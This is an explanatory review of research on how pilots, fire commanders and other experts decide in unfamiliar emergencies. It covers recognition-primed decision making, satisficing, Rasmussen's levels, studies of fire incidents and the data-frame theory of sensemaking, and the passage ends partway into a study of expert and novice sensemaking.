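# How human experts decide in unprecedented emergencies and crises

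## What makes an emergency unprecedented, and how crisis decisions are studied

An emergency is a dangerous situation that leaves little time to decide. Most emergencies recur, so people prepare for them. Airlines rehearse engine failures, fire services drill for house fires, and hospitals write protocols for cardiac arrest. An emergency is unprecedented when the person deciding has no experience of it and no procedure that fits. Pilots, doctors, plant operators, military officers and heads of government have all faced such emergencies, some with great success. Researchers in psychology, engineering and public administration have tried to establish how they chose what to do.

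In a familiar emergency, experts mostly recognise what they are facing and act on it. It is much less clear what they do when no familiar pattern fits. They may work out the consequences of the actions open to them, treat the situation as if it were a familiar one, or freeze. One person could do all three within an hour, so it matters when each response occurs and how often it ends well.

### Three degrees of novelty

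In the mildest kind of novelty, only the timing is unexpected. The crew has practised for the event and has a procedure for it, but did not know when it would happen. Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, quote a pilot who shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years of flying and felt "like I had done it a thousand times before". Anaesthetists think through what may go wrong before an operation, and when one of those things happens, only the timing surprises them, according to work by Cuvelier and colleagues that Paries and Somvang (2017) discuss in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator.

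An unfamiliar combination of known faults is harder. In 2010 an engine of Qantas Flight 32 failed catastrophically, and a cascade of failure messages followed on the cockpit display. *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events* (Pruchnicki, Key and Rao, 2019) recounts that the crew could not attempt every checklist before landing, so they worked out their own procedures. Nobody had written the right procedure for them because faults can combine in too many ways. An aircraft with a hundred possible faults has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples, and designers can cover only the single faults and a few of the pairs. Ron Westrum, whose classification of threats Paries and Somvang also review, places the explosion aboard the Apollo 13 spacecraft among such threats, because there are too many similar, improbable disasters for anyone to prepare a response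 to each, and people have to improvise.

Westrum's example of an event nobody prepared for is the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, which required responders to change their whole picture of what could happen before they could respond sensibly. Zvi Lanir, who studied the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, called this fundamental surprise. He distinguished it from situational surprise, in which an event is unexpected but fits existing beliefs. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* illustrates the difference with a lottery, where winning with a ticket you bought is a situational surprise and winning without having bought one is a fundamental surprise. Watching the draw could not have prepared anyone for the second kind, because nobody could have said in advance what to watch for.

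These degrees have no sharp boundaries, and people in an emergency often cannot tell which one they face. Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, describe a large teaching hospital that lost nearly all its computer systems for 67 hours. A network component failed first, and the staff understood the fault and replaced the part. The hospital had been through a total computer failure 13 years earlier, so this looked like another. But the system would not restart. A second component had failed independently, and modules left behind by an abandoned project blocked the restart. The same project had also changed the permissions on the start-up files, so no one in the computer department could correct them. The staff had believed that only sabotage could do this. They took about 36 hours to fully understand what had happened, and by then senior managers had accepted the broken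 part as the explanation and were hard to persuade otherwise. The incident thus involved a known fault, an unfamiliar combination of faults and a mistaken belief about how the system worked, and people settled first on the most familiar explanation.

Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who study crisis leadership at Harvard, identify three sources of novelty: an unprecedented event, extreme scale, and several emergencies happening at once. Tom LoBianco gives their examples in a 2025 article for the Harvard Kennedy School. The Los Angeles fires of that year were a familiar hazard, but on a scale that exceeded everything planned for. With Covid-19, officials made the hospital managers' error on a global scale, at first mistaking it for a more familiar kind of outbreak.

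The best-known figures on whether the degree of novelty affects how well people cope come from aviation. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) sorted 107 reports that pilots had filed with a voluntary American reporting system. They classed 22 of the events as "textbook" emergencies, which generally meant that a single system had failed, crews practised the failure intensively in the simulator, and a good checklist existed. They judged that 19 of these 22 events (86 per cent) had gone well, compared with 6 of the other 85 (7 per cent).

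The gap is very large, and some of it is surely real, but it does not measure the effect of novelty alone. The definition of a textbook emergency combines practice, simplicity and a good checklist, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference. An event also counted as badly handled if the checklist or other people's conduct was at fault, whatever the pilots did. Non-textbook emergencies included known problems, such as landing gear that would not retract, for which one pilot complained that the company had no checklist. Pilots chose which incidents to report, and nobody verified their accounts. Paries and Somvang conclude from the same figures that lack of anticipation disrupts people much more than the severity of the threat does. The count cannot support that comparison, because it does not separate grave emergencies from slight ones.

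Most research on emergency decisions concerns events that people have trained for and unfamiliar combinations of familiar problems. Events nobody prepared for are rare, and each tends to happen once, to one group of people, so researchers cannot repeat it or compare many people's responses to it. Conclusions about the most extreme emergencies therefore rely on a few case histories and on extrapolation from milder events.

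### Expected value, heuristics and satisficing

What would it mean to work out the consequences of an action properly? The usual standard is expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If action *a* has *n* possible outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV(*a*) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total.

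In an invented example, a fire commander has four people trapped on an upper floor and counts each person saved as +1 and each firefighter killed as −1. Sending a team up the stairs has a 0.7 chance of saving all four and a 0.3 chance of saving nobody and killing two firefighters, so its expected value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.2. Using ladders at the windows is certain to save exactly two people, for an expected value of 2, so the stairs are slightly better. But if the chance of success on the stairs is 0.6, their expected value falls to 1.6 and the ladders are better. The stairs are the better choice only if their chance of success is above two-thirds, and a commander who has never seen such a building burn has no past cases from which to estimate that chance.

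Expected utility theory refines the standard by replacing raw values with a measure of how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome. Bearman, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *The current state and future needs of decision making*, a study of Australian emergency services, explain why neither version helps much in practice. Commanders rarely have the information or the time, most people can't hold the calculations in their heads, and the situation will probably have changed before anyone finishes them. Unprecedented emergencies add a more basic difficulty, because the formula requires a list of possible outcomes and a fundamental surprise is an outcome that was not on the list.

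People therefore use heuristics, which are simple rules, learned or designed, for choosing an action without working out all its consequences. One example is "if the roof sags, get everyone out." Some psychologists have studied heuristics mainly as a source of systematic error, while others have studied them as a sensible way to decide with limited time and attention.

The heuristic that matters most for emergencies is satisficing, which the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) defines it as searching for an alternative that meets an aspiration level, without trying to find the best one. The fire commander might set the level at "get at least two people out and lose nobody". If ladders come to mind first, the search ends there because they meet that level. The commander never compares them with the stairs, which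 would save 0.2 more lives on average under the first set of numbers. But the ladders go up at once, which may more than make up the difference because a fire grows while people deliberate.

A commander who satisfices still has to predict whether the ladders will work. In a familiar fire, experience supplies both the option and the judgement that it will work. When the fire is unfamiliar, the first option that comes to mind may suit a different kind of fire, and the commander may be testing it against a mistaken understanding of the building.

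### Rasmussen's three levels

How much thought people give to an action depends on how familiar the situation is. Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out the most influential version of this idea in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), a paper he wrote with the operators of large industrial plants in mind.

Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control, as when a pilot holds the wings level or a cyclist keeps upright. In rule-based behaviour a person consciously matches the situation to a stored rule or procedure, which may come from experience, from instruction or from a manual. The goal often stays unspoken at this level, because the rule has worked before and that is reason enough to follow it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins where the rules run out. The person now has to state the goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or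 in a mental model of how the system works. (The name is a little misleading. Somebody at this level may know less about the situation than somebody following a rule, but has to reason from whatever general knowledge there is.)

Operators can use the same instrument reading differently at each level. An operator who nudges a valve to keep a needle centred is using the reading as a signal. One who thinks "high level, so procedure four" is using it as a sign, a cue that calls up a rule. One who asks what physical process could have moved the needle there is using it as a symbol, something to reason with. Signs are quick to use, but Rasmussen argued that they don't help predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

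Rasmussen illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. One operator told Congress that he had taken a high gauge reading to mean too much water in the system, because he interpreted it according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had foreseen. Another recalled that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by". There was no procedure for their situation, and Rasmussen saw in this how hard it is to stop looking for a rule that doesn't exist.

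His levels map quite well onto two of the three responses to an unfamiliar emergency. Working out consequences is knowledge-based behaviour, and forcing the situation into an old template is rule-based behaviour with the wrong rule. The scheme has no level for the third response, freezing. Each step up the levels demands more mental effort, and Paries and Somvang write in their review that operators go up as little as they can while staying effective. This habit is a good one on almost every working day, but the scheme suggests it is also why people hold on to rules for so long.

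Some evidence suggests that experts do shift from recognition to reasoning when an incident is unfamiliar. Bearman and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which McLennan and others found that fire commanders relied largely on recognition when an incident was clear, familiar and well resourced. In opaque, unfamiliar and under-resourced incidents, the commanders reasoned more. They formed a working hypothesis, acted on it cautiously and revised it when feedback contradicted it. In a 2017 study of maritime rescuers in the Baltic, Steigenberger and others found that analysis played a larger part as tasks grew more complex, but that the rescuers returned to somewhat more intuitive decisions at very high complexity. If that holds generally, people may reason least in the most extreme emergencies, but the study relied on simulations and field exercises, so it cannot settle the question.

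### Where the evidence comes from

Until the 1980s, most research on decisions was done in laboratories, often with novices solving small artificial problems that had known right answers. It established that people do not choose as expected utility theory says they should. Gary Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, argues that it revealed little about how they do choose. Training and decision aids based on the formal standards had not improved decisions either, and people in the field found them cumbersome. The US Army began to fund field research in the mid-1980s. The Navy became interested after the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988. The first conference was held in 1989, and the field became known as naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure,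 uncertainty and high stakes. Klein is one of the field's founders, and his account reflects that perspective. Still, researchers at the conference who had separately studied different professions had reached much the same conclusion, that experts use experience to classify a situation quickly and seldom compare options.

Researchers in this field typically use interviews. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the critical decision method in 1988 with fire commanders. An interviewer takes an expert back through a real, non-routine incident and probes each point where another choice was possible. *Critical Decision Method*, on Gary Klein's website, outlines the procedure. Interviews can reveal what the expert noticed, expected and feared, which a camera can't record, but they depend on the expert's memory and awareness of their own thinking. Rasmussen thought that people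 can report the rules they follow but not how they exercise a skill or what information they base it on. The Australian survey also gives some reason for caution, because most of the emergency managers whom Bearman and colleagues questioned used a mixture of recognition and analysis but seemed unaware of the strengths and limits of either.

Simulator studies do not rely on memory, and they let a researcher put twenty crews through the same failure, time every action and see how widely the crews differ. But someone has to imagine the failure before it can be programmed, and the crews know they will not be hurt. Observing ordinary training covers an even narrower range of situations. Burian and colleagues found that American airline crews rarely, if ever, met a simulated situation that had no checklist, and did not typically meet one in which the checklist failed to work.

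Laboratory tasks remain the strongest evidence about cause. If an experimenter randomly assigns people to decide with or without time pressure, a difference between the groups is due to the time pressure. However, the same difference might not appear in a captain with 20,000 flying hours, and most experiments have not tested captains.

Accident inquiries provide detail that no experiment could reproduce. Burian and colleagues reprint part of a cockpit recording from an airliner with failing flight controls. A dispatcher tells the captain that landing in Los Angeles would probably mean a delay of an hour or more, and the captain answers, "boy you put me in a spot here". An interviewer months later would be unlikely to capture the pressure in that exchange so exactly. However, inquiries mostly follow disasters, and investigators know the outcome, which can influence what they see as an obvious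 mistake.

Since these methods fail in different ways, some researchers combine them. For a NASA study of emergency checklists, Burian interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, observed a similar number of pilots in simulator training, and analysed the checklists, incident reports and accident reports.

Researchers can use almost none of these methods to study national leaders. No one has tested a president in a controlled series of nuclear crises, and memoirs are a poor substitute for interviews. Researchers rely instead on archived minutes, cables, tape recordings and diaries from the days of the crisis. These records can show what a leader's advisers knew and argued before anyone knew how the crisis would end. But they include only what someone recorded and a government later released, so they may omit reasons the leader never voiced.

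## Recognising a situation and imagining how an action will turn out

When Gary Klein's team began interviewing fire commanders in 1985, the commanders said they never made decisions. They saw what a fire required and did it, usually in less than a minute. The team used these interviews to develop the recognition-primed decision model, in which a person recognises a situation as typical and takes the first workable action that comes to mind. The model includes both matching a situation to a template and imagining an action's consequences, so it is a good starting point for asking which of these experts use when an emergency is new to them.

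### How the model works

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a fire at a plastics factory that illustrates the parts of the model. The commander saw smoke at the front of the building and took it for a simple fire. He therefore knew which cues to watch (the colour of the smoke), what to expect (whitish smoke within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the flames), what goal was realistic (putting the fire out at its source) and what action was typical (aiming the hoses at the smoke). When the smoke did not turn white, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His crew then reported that the roof at the back felt spongy, so he went up, felt it himself and ordered everyone off.

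The model has three variations. In the simplest, the decision maker matches the situation to a familiar type. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who had taken his hoses into a burning house. When Klein asked why he had not worked from outside, the firefighter explained that this would have driven the fire deeper into the building. He had taken account of the structure and the distance to the neighbouring houses, but never felt he had another option.

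A commander turns to diagnosis when the situation is unclear or an expectation fails. He builds a story to explain what has happened, and looks for another if a new fact contradicts it. Such a story is one kind of frame, the explanation a person uses to decide which facts matter. The commander is choosing between explanations, and his action usually follows from the one he chooses.

In the last variation, the commander knows what he is facing but doubts whether the obvious action will work. He uses mental simulation, imagining step by step how the action would play out. If it works, he goes ahead. If he finds a problem, he changes the action, and if he can't fix it, he tries the next option. One rescue commander in the study reached a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside and no working doors. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that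 the roof supports had already snapped, and spent a few seconds imagining how his crew would push the roof off, support the driver's back and turn him as they lifted. He ran through the plan at least twice in his head, and it worked each time. It also worked when the crew carried it out.

The model is meant to fill a gap in Simon's idea of satisficing, which did not explain why good options should come to mind early. Klein and colleagues argued that experience makes a workable option come to mind first. All three variations of the model draw on a stock of similar cases.

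### What the fireground study found

The researchers had guessed that commanders under time pressure would compare just two options, which they thought was a radical idea, but the commanders usually didn't compare options at all.

Researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' service about 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that had challenged them. Using an early version of the critical decision method, they identified 156 decision points. Often the officer could not think of an alternative to what he had done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an alternative themselves.

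The researchers judged that the officer had matched the situation to a familiar type at 127 of the 156 decision points, compared options at 18, and constructed a new option for an unfamiliar situation at 11. Officers reasoned from a single remembered event in only three cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.

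These figures are less reliable than they look because they rest on memory and are subject to the biases of interviews. Coding one incident took three to seven hours, so the team did not measure whether two independent coders would agree. Instead, colleagues read and criticised each analysis. Klein and colleagues presented the data only as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. On the other hand, they had asked for difficult incidents and probed first for deliberate comparison, and both choices should have led them to find more cases of it.

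*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990), a later study, did measure agreement between coders. It followed 17 very experienced commanders directing thousands of people at a large forest fire, and coded separately how each commander had understood the situation and how he had chosen an action. On a sample of 18 decision points, two coders agreed 89 per cent of the time about how the commander had understood the situation and 94 per cent about how he had chosen an action. Of all 110 points, 51 per cent involved recognition in both understanding the situation and choosing an action, and at 45 per cent the commander had compared options. The earlier study's 80 per cent came from a coarser scheme, which counted a decision as recognition even if the officer had weighed up rival explanations before acting. The forest fire also allowed more time and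 required more negotiation, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one, but it does mean that the claim that experts hardly ever compare options is much less true of emergencies in general than of urgent decisions by one person in charge.

### The pumping station fire

One fire in the original study was unlike anything the crews had known. On Christmas Eve, a tank ruptured at a rural oil and gas pumping station, and the burning oil sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was −40°F, and the site had no water and very little foam. Fire companies from six small towns had to work together without a clear commander, in masks that made it hard to recognise one another. One officer saw blank stares even from some of the most able men, and another said later that "our heads were like stone".

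Two officers described this fire, and the researchers treated it as three incidents with 22 decision points. The researchers' tables make it possible to compare this fire with the rest of their data.

| | Other incidents | Pumping station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 134 | 22 |
| Matching a familiar pattern | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Comparing options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Constructing a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |
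| Taking more than five minutes | 0 | 9 (41%) |
| High time pressure (top two of four levels) | 92 (69%) | 3 (14%) |

(Klein and colleagues write that the crews deliberated over roughly 59 per cent of the pumping station decisions. Their own table gives 36 per cent, or 55 per cent with the constructed options included.)

Recognition fell by about half, and deliberation and invention made up the difference. This is some of the most direct evidence on how people decide when familiar patterns no longer apply, and they do not seem to force every problem into an old template. But the two columns differ in much more than novelty.

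The pumping station fire burned for a week, so officers there may have deliberated more simply because they had time. The researchers rated the time pressure at each decision point on a four-level scale, which allows a rough check. At the second-lowest level, officers matched a pattern at 33 of 40 points in the other incidents and at 7 of 16 at the pumping station. The gap therefore remains at the same rated pressure, although the numbers are small and the researchers mostly inferred the ratings.

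Group consultation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Officers from several departments made nearly all the deliberated decisions at the pumping station together, and a group has to discuss its options out loud. The commanders at the forest fire were highly expert in exactly that kind of fire, but they still compared options at 45 per cent of the decision points, mostly when a decision involved negotiating with other people. The group at the pumping station might have produced similar figures even in a familiar fire.

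Lack of skill may also have played a part. Klein and colleagues did not regard the local crews as experts in this kind of fire, and Taynor and colleagues report from an earlier comparison that less experienced commanders compare options more often anyway. This confound can't really be removed when an emergency is new to everyone, because everyone is then a novice. But this fire was new only to the people fighting it. The pipeline company eventually brought in specialists from the south, who knew at once what to do and what equipment to send for. This may be the most telling comparison in the study, because the specialists and the local crews faced the same fire with different levels of experience.

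Deliberation helped the local crews prevent harm, but they did not find a way to put the fire out. The wind broke up their first foam attack, and when they had special steel pipes made to carry foam over the rim of a tank, the heat burned the foam off. One captain remembered two earlier rim fires that crews had put out by climbing the tank with a hose. The group judged this too dangerous, though specialists later succeeded with a climb. The crews did move residents out of nearby houses and block a ditch along which burning oil might have reached a chemical plant, and no one was seriously injured.

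Other fires show the same mixture on a smaller scale. For *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) interviewed 16 commanders in Britain and Nigeria about difficult incidents and classified 65 decisions. About a quarter followed standard procedure, 63 per cent adapted it, and 12 per cent were creative, meaning that no rule or pattern applied. One commander whose hydrants had almost no pressure had his crew dig a temporary dam to store water. Another described his experience as a set of templates. He said "you may only have 5 or 6", and that most incidents would fit one of them. The 12 per cent is only a rough guide, because it relies partly on the commanders' own judgement of whether they had been creative. The findings still suggest that most decisions, even in a hard incident, are variations on known methods.

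### Noticing that nothing fits

The best-known case in the fireground study involves an officer who acted well without understanding what was happening. A captain led his crew into a two-and-a-half-storey house that showed smoke but no flames from outside. Beyond the living room they saw flames shooting up now and then in an adjoining room. They turned their hose on the fire, but the water did not reduce the heat. The captain, who habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, noticed that the room was extremely hot and strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. He stayed behind because the crew thought that a man was missing, and he was at the window asking about him when the floor of the next room collapsed and he had to jump. The fire had been in the basement beneath them, where the hose could not reach it and the floor muffled the noise.

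The captain credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest instead that the heat, the noise and the effect of water did not fit together in this house as they had in his experience. He could therefore tell that the fire was not typical without knowing what it was.

Experience of ordinary cases can therefore warn somebody about an extraordinary one, which is encouraging for unprecedented emergencies. But the captain could leave, which was the right action under almost any explanation, and a pilot in flight or a surgeon in the middle of an operation has no equivalent. Basement fires are also common, even though he had not thought of one here. The researchers found only three such mismatches among their 156 decision points and counted all three under pattern matching, so the study can't show how often commanders miss a mismatch. A crew that missed one and stayed on the floor would have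 appeared in an accident inquiry instead of this study.

### How much experts simulate

Mental simulation is the part of the model closest to working out consequences. Klein and colleagues call it a common strategy but do not count how often experts use it. The forest fire study comes closest to a count. At 47 of its 110 decision points, the commander chose an action automatically. At 14, he considered a single option, or several one after another, by imagining them or thinking through what would follow. At the other 49, he compared options side by side, and may have imagined some of them too. On these figures, experts working in their own field often act without consciously simulating anything.

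When experts do simulate an action, the results can be impressive and still go wrong. One fireground commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign. He first considered the standard harness, which fastens at the front, but saw that turning her over to put it on would endanger her and his crew. He judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back, and tests the next day proved him right. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, then tried to think of another way to use it but gave up because that was too complicated. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, and which has one buckle and goes on easily from behind. He considered all these options in less than a minute.

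Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender, so she slipped out of the belt as the crew guided her down. Luckily, she fell into the arms of firefighters on a ladder below. The commander had correctly predicted how each device would go on but had not thought about whether the belt would hold her. He realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

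Klein and Beth Crandall, who studied mental simulation in the 1990s, found that people usually limit their simulations to about three moving parts and half a dozen steps. That is enough to work out how to lift a driver out of a car, but not to simulate a reactor or an aircraft with several interacting faults, where people have to leave out most of the system and may not know which parts matter. Simulation can also help people hold on to a mistaken belief. Klein looked at 25 fireground decisions that had been labelled poor and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. In some of the other cases, the commander had all the information he needed but explained away each clue that didn't fit his mistaken belief. The more easily people can imagine how events might have come about, the more easily they can explain away such clues.

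Interviews may overstate how much thinking went into a decision, since people asked to explain one tend to supply reasons. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) therefore used first-person video from British commanders at real incidents. They had the footage coded independently and played it back to help the commanders recall what they had been thinking. The commanders departed markedly from the official model of gathering information, forming a plan and then acting. They often went straight from gathering information to acting, without an explicit plan. This finding agrees well with the American interviews and does not depend on memory alone, although a commander may imagine an outcome without saying so.

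Training may lead people to simulate more. Cohen-Hatton and Honey, in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, compared standard training with a version that taught "decision controls", which are prompts to ask, before acting, what the goal is, what is likely to happen and whether the benefit justifies the risk. According to Wildfire Today, a news site on wildland fire, the research covered 48 commanders from 11 British fire services, and the training lasted one hour. Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the emergency services* reports that the training had a marked effect and that those who received it shared their goals with colleagues more. National guidance for British commanders now includes the method. If an hour is enough to change how experienced officers plan, they presumably could already plan this way but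 normally don't. However, more planning does not necessarily mean fewer casualties, and the research is even weaker evidence about events that nobody has trained for.

In one experiment, fire commanders departed from procedure less often in an unusual emergency than in a fire that ordinary procedure could handle. British fire services allow such departures in certain conditions, for example to save a life. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, put 43 commanders through two simulated incidents. In one, five children had fallen into a remote sinkhole and the rules permitted improvisation. In the other, a contained fire in a high-rise flat threatened nobody and the ordinary procedure was adequate. Only 10 commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with 23 at the flat fire.

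Commanders followed procedure more at the sinkhole, where they seemed to need their own judgement more, than at the flat. Butler and colleagues expected something like this, because laboratory work links acute stress to greater reliance on rules, and the sinkhole was the more stressful incident. But departing from procedure was also more dangerous there. At the flat it meant sending in one hose crew without a second to protect its escape route, while at the sinkhole it could mean lowering a firefighter on equipment that could not bring them back up. A commander who carefully imagined that descent might well have decided to wait for the specialist rope team. Following procedure does not prove that a commander failed to think, so the experiment is better evidence of what commanders do in such a case than of why they do it.

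### Whether thinking longer helps

Quick and slow decisions are hard to compare in a real emergency because nobody can repeat the event. Chess makes the comparison easier, since strong players choose moves partly by recognition and a computer can rate each move. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) describes an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues, at Florida State University and the University of Leuven, gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think. The players did better with more thought, so an expert's first idea may be good without being the best that expert can do.

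The quality of a first idea also depends on the person's skill. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) reports that less skilled players were more vulnerable in short-term tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially when they had to hurry. When researchers repeated that experiment with players slightly weaker than the original experts, the weaker players' first move was no longer clearly better than the others they considered. *When should I trust my gut* (2012) also found, in two experiments on basketball and on spotting fake designer handbags, that intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. People new to a problem therefore have less reason to trust their first answer, and everyone is at least partly new to an unprecedented emergency.

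Thinking longer helps most when people understand the system and the situation doesn't change while they think. A chess player can work out consequences exactly because the pieces always move in the same way and the position stays put between moves. A new emergency may meet neither condition. The crews at the pumping station had days, but they still could not work out whether the foam would hold, because they lacked the knowledge to make use of the time.

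Experienced people seem to start with intuition and switch to deliberation when no pattern fits or when they will have to justify their choice. Okoli and Hatami-Marbini (2021) reach this conclusion in *Managing Complex Crises through the Lens of Intuitive Expertise*, a review of research on crisis managers. This approach is sensible if people notice that no pattern fits, but the hospital managers who mistook a new computer failure for an old one had no reason to switch.

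### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, published a joint paper on when intuition can be trusted. They had expected to disagree on much, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to reliably predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities. They did not accept confidence as a substitute, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

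In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler stress that learning of this kind requires immediate and accurate feedback. Ordinary firefighting provides plenty of it. A commander who aims water at the base of a fire finds out within a minute, from the colour of the smoke, whether the guess was right, and may do this hundreds of times in a career.

An unprecedented emergency fails the second condition almost by definition, since the person has never met it before. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, makes the same point about terrorist attacks, earthquakes and other major incidents, which are too rare and too different from one another for commanders to build expertise in them. The first condition may still hold. Burning oil follows regular patterns whether or not the local fire chief has studied them, and the specialists at the pumping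 station had learned those patterns elsewhere. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, observe that true expertise often shows only in rare problems at the edge of a field, but the people who solve these problems are usually specialists in them, for whom they are not rare.

However, Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to single judgements, and a new emergency consists largely of familiar elements. Early in the pumping station fire, one captain noticed oil in a ditch and a fierce wind blowing towards his men from the burning tanks, so he pulled them back before the fire could spread along the ditch. He had never seen a fire of that size, but he had good reason to trust what he knew about wind and burning liquid. He had no such basis for judging whether the next tank would burst, so only the first judgement came close to meeting the conditions.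 The two judgements may feel much the same to the person making them, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Someone in a new situation can make up for part of their missing experience by predicting what an action should do, trying it on a small scale and watching for the result, as the commander at the plastics factory did when he waited for white smoke. How well this works depends on how quickly and easily they can get a result. At the pumping station, each attack on the burning tank took hours to prepare, so the crews learned only a handful of lessons in their first two days, mostly that the foam had not worked.

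## Building an explanation and revising it when facts do not fit

Someone who notices that no familiar pattern fits still has to work out what is happening. Klein's fire commanders built a story and looked for another when a new fact contradicted it, but the recognition-primed decision model does not explain how people build such a story or what makes them give it up. In 2007, Gary Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso addressed both questions with the data-frame theory of sensemaking. Sensemaking means fitting facts to a frame and a frame to facts, often after a surprise.

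### Facts and frames

People choose a frame to explain the facts, but the frame they hold also affects which facts they notice. *How Experts Sensemake*, a Commoncog essay that quotes the 2007 chapter at length, gives an example from a Marine Corps exercise. A sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported one tank. A brigadier general looking at the same desert knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he searched the places from which a second tank could protect the first. He found one, and kept searching this way until he had located a whole tank company and its camouflaged supply post.

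A frame usually starts from at most three or four facts, which the theory calls anchors. After two Army helicopters collided, a staff officer first blamed night-vision goggles, because all he knew was that it had been dark. Then he heard about bad weather and blamed that. Next he learned that the rear helicopter had been carrying a load in a sling, which makes a helicopter hard to slow down, but he could not see why anyone had put the least agile aircraft at the back. Finally he found out that the wind had shifted and the crews had switched to an approach they had never rehearsed, which explained both the crash and the order of the aircraft.

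The rest of a frame comes from what the person already knows. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report on three years of research for the US Army, concludes that even experts rarely have a complete mental model of a complex system. They assemble a model on the spot from fragments of knowledge, such as local causes and effects, rules of thumb and remembered patterns.

### A lost pilot

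The theory describes six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing it with another, seeking a new one and replacing the old one. Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, illustrate most of them with the case of Joe, a student pilot who got lost over Ohio while flying solo in a small Cessna.

Joe's frame was his planned route, and he elaborated it by matching the towns below him to his map. The first town looked too large, so he supposed it had grown since the map was made. The first runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the direction on the map, and this did not bother him either. About half an hour into the flight, he passed another town that looked wrong and a runway that was more than 45 degrees off. He then questioned the frame and thought he might be lost.

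Joe checked his instruments, which showed him on course, and flew on. He was preserving the frame, which is often the right thing to do because sometimes an observation that does not fit is wrong. Preserving the frame is a fixation error when the frame is wrong and the evidence against it is available. Joe could not tell from his check whether he was making this error, because the directional gyroscope, the instrument that showed his heading, was off by about 20 degrees.

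He then noticed that the land below was wooded. Farmers in Ohio had cleared all the flat land, he reasoned, so this land must be hilly, and the map showed higher ground to the east. But he kept his frame until he reached the Ohio River and could not match its bends and smokestacks to the place where he expected to cross it. He then looked for a new frame, using the river as an anchor, and replaced the old one when he worked out that he was 30 to 40 miles east of his route. He planned a new course and landed safely.

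Phillips and Battaglia found that nurses in neonatal intensive care, unlike Joe, compare two frames side by side. They collect evidence that a premature baby is well while also building the case that the baby has an infection. Commoncog quotes one nurse who noticed that a normally alert baby lay limp in her mother's arms, although the monitors showed nothing wrong. Over the next few hours the baby turned grey and stopped digesting her food, and laboratory tests then confirmed an infection.

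Joe had evidence against his frame from the first town on, but each discrepancy was small and had an innocent explanation. The trees and the river helped him because they did not depend on the faulty gyroscope. In a new emergency, someone may become more confident without learning anything if they only recheck the same instrument.

These stories fit the theory well, but almost any story would, because the six activities cover nearly everything a person can do with an explanation. The theory does not predict whether a pilot will preserve his frame or question it at the second runway. It is therefore more useful for describing cases than for predicting what people will do.

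### Whether experts revise more readily

Sieck and colleagues tested whether experts doubt their explanations more than novices do. They studied five experts and six novices in information operations, the branch of the US Army that tries to influence what people think and decide. The participants read a series of situation reports from peacekeeping in Bosnia and said aloud what they thought was going on. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, but the relevant messages were mixed in with many about other matters.

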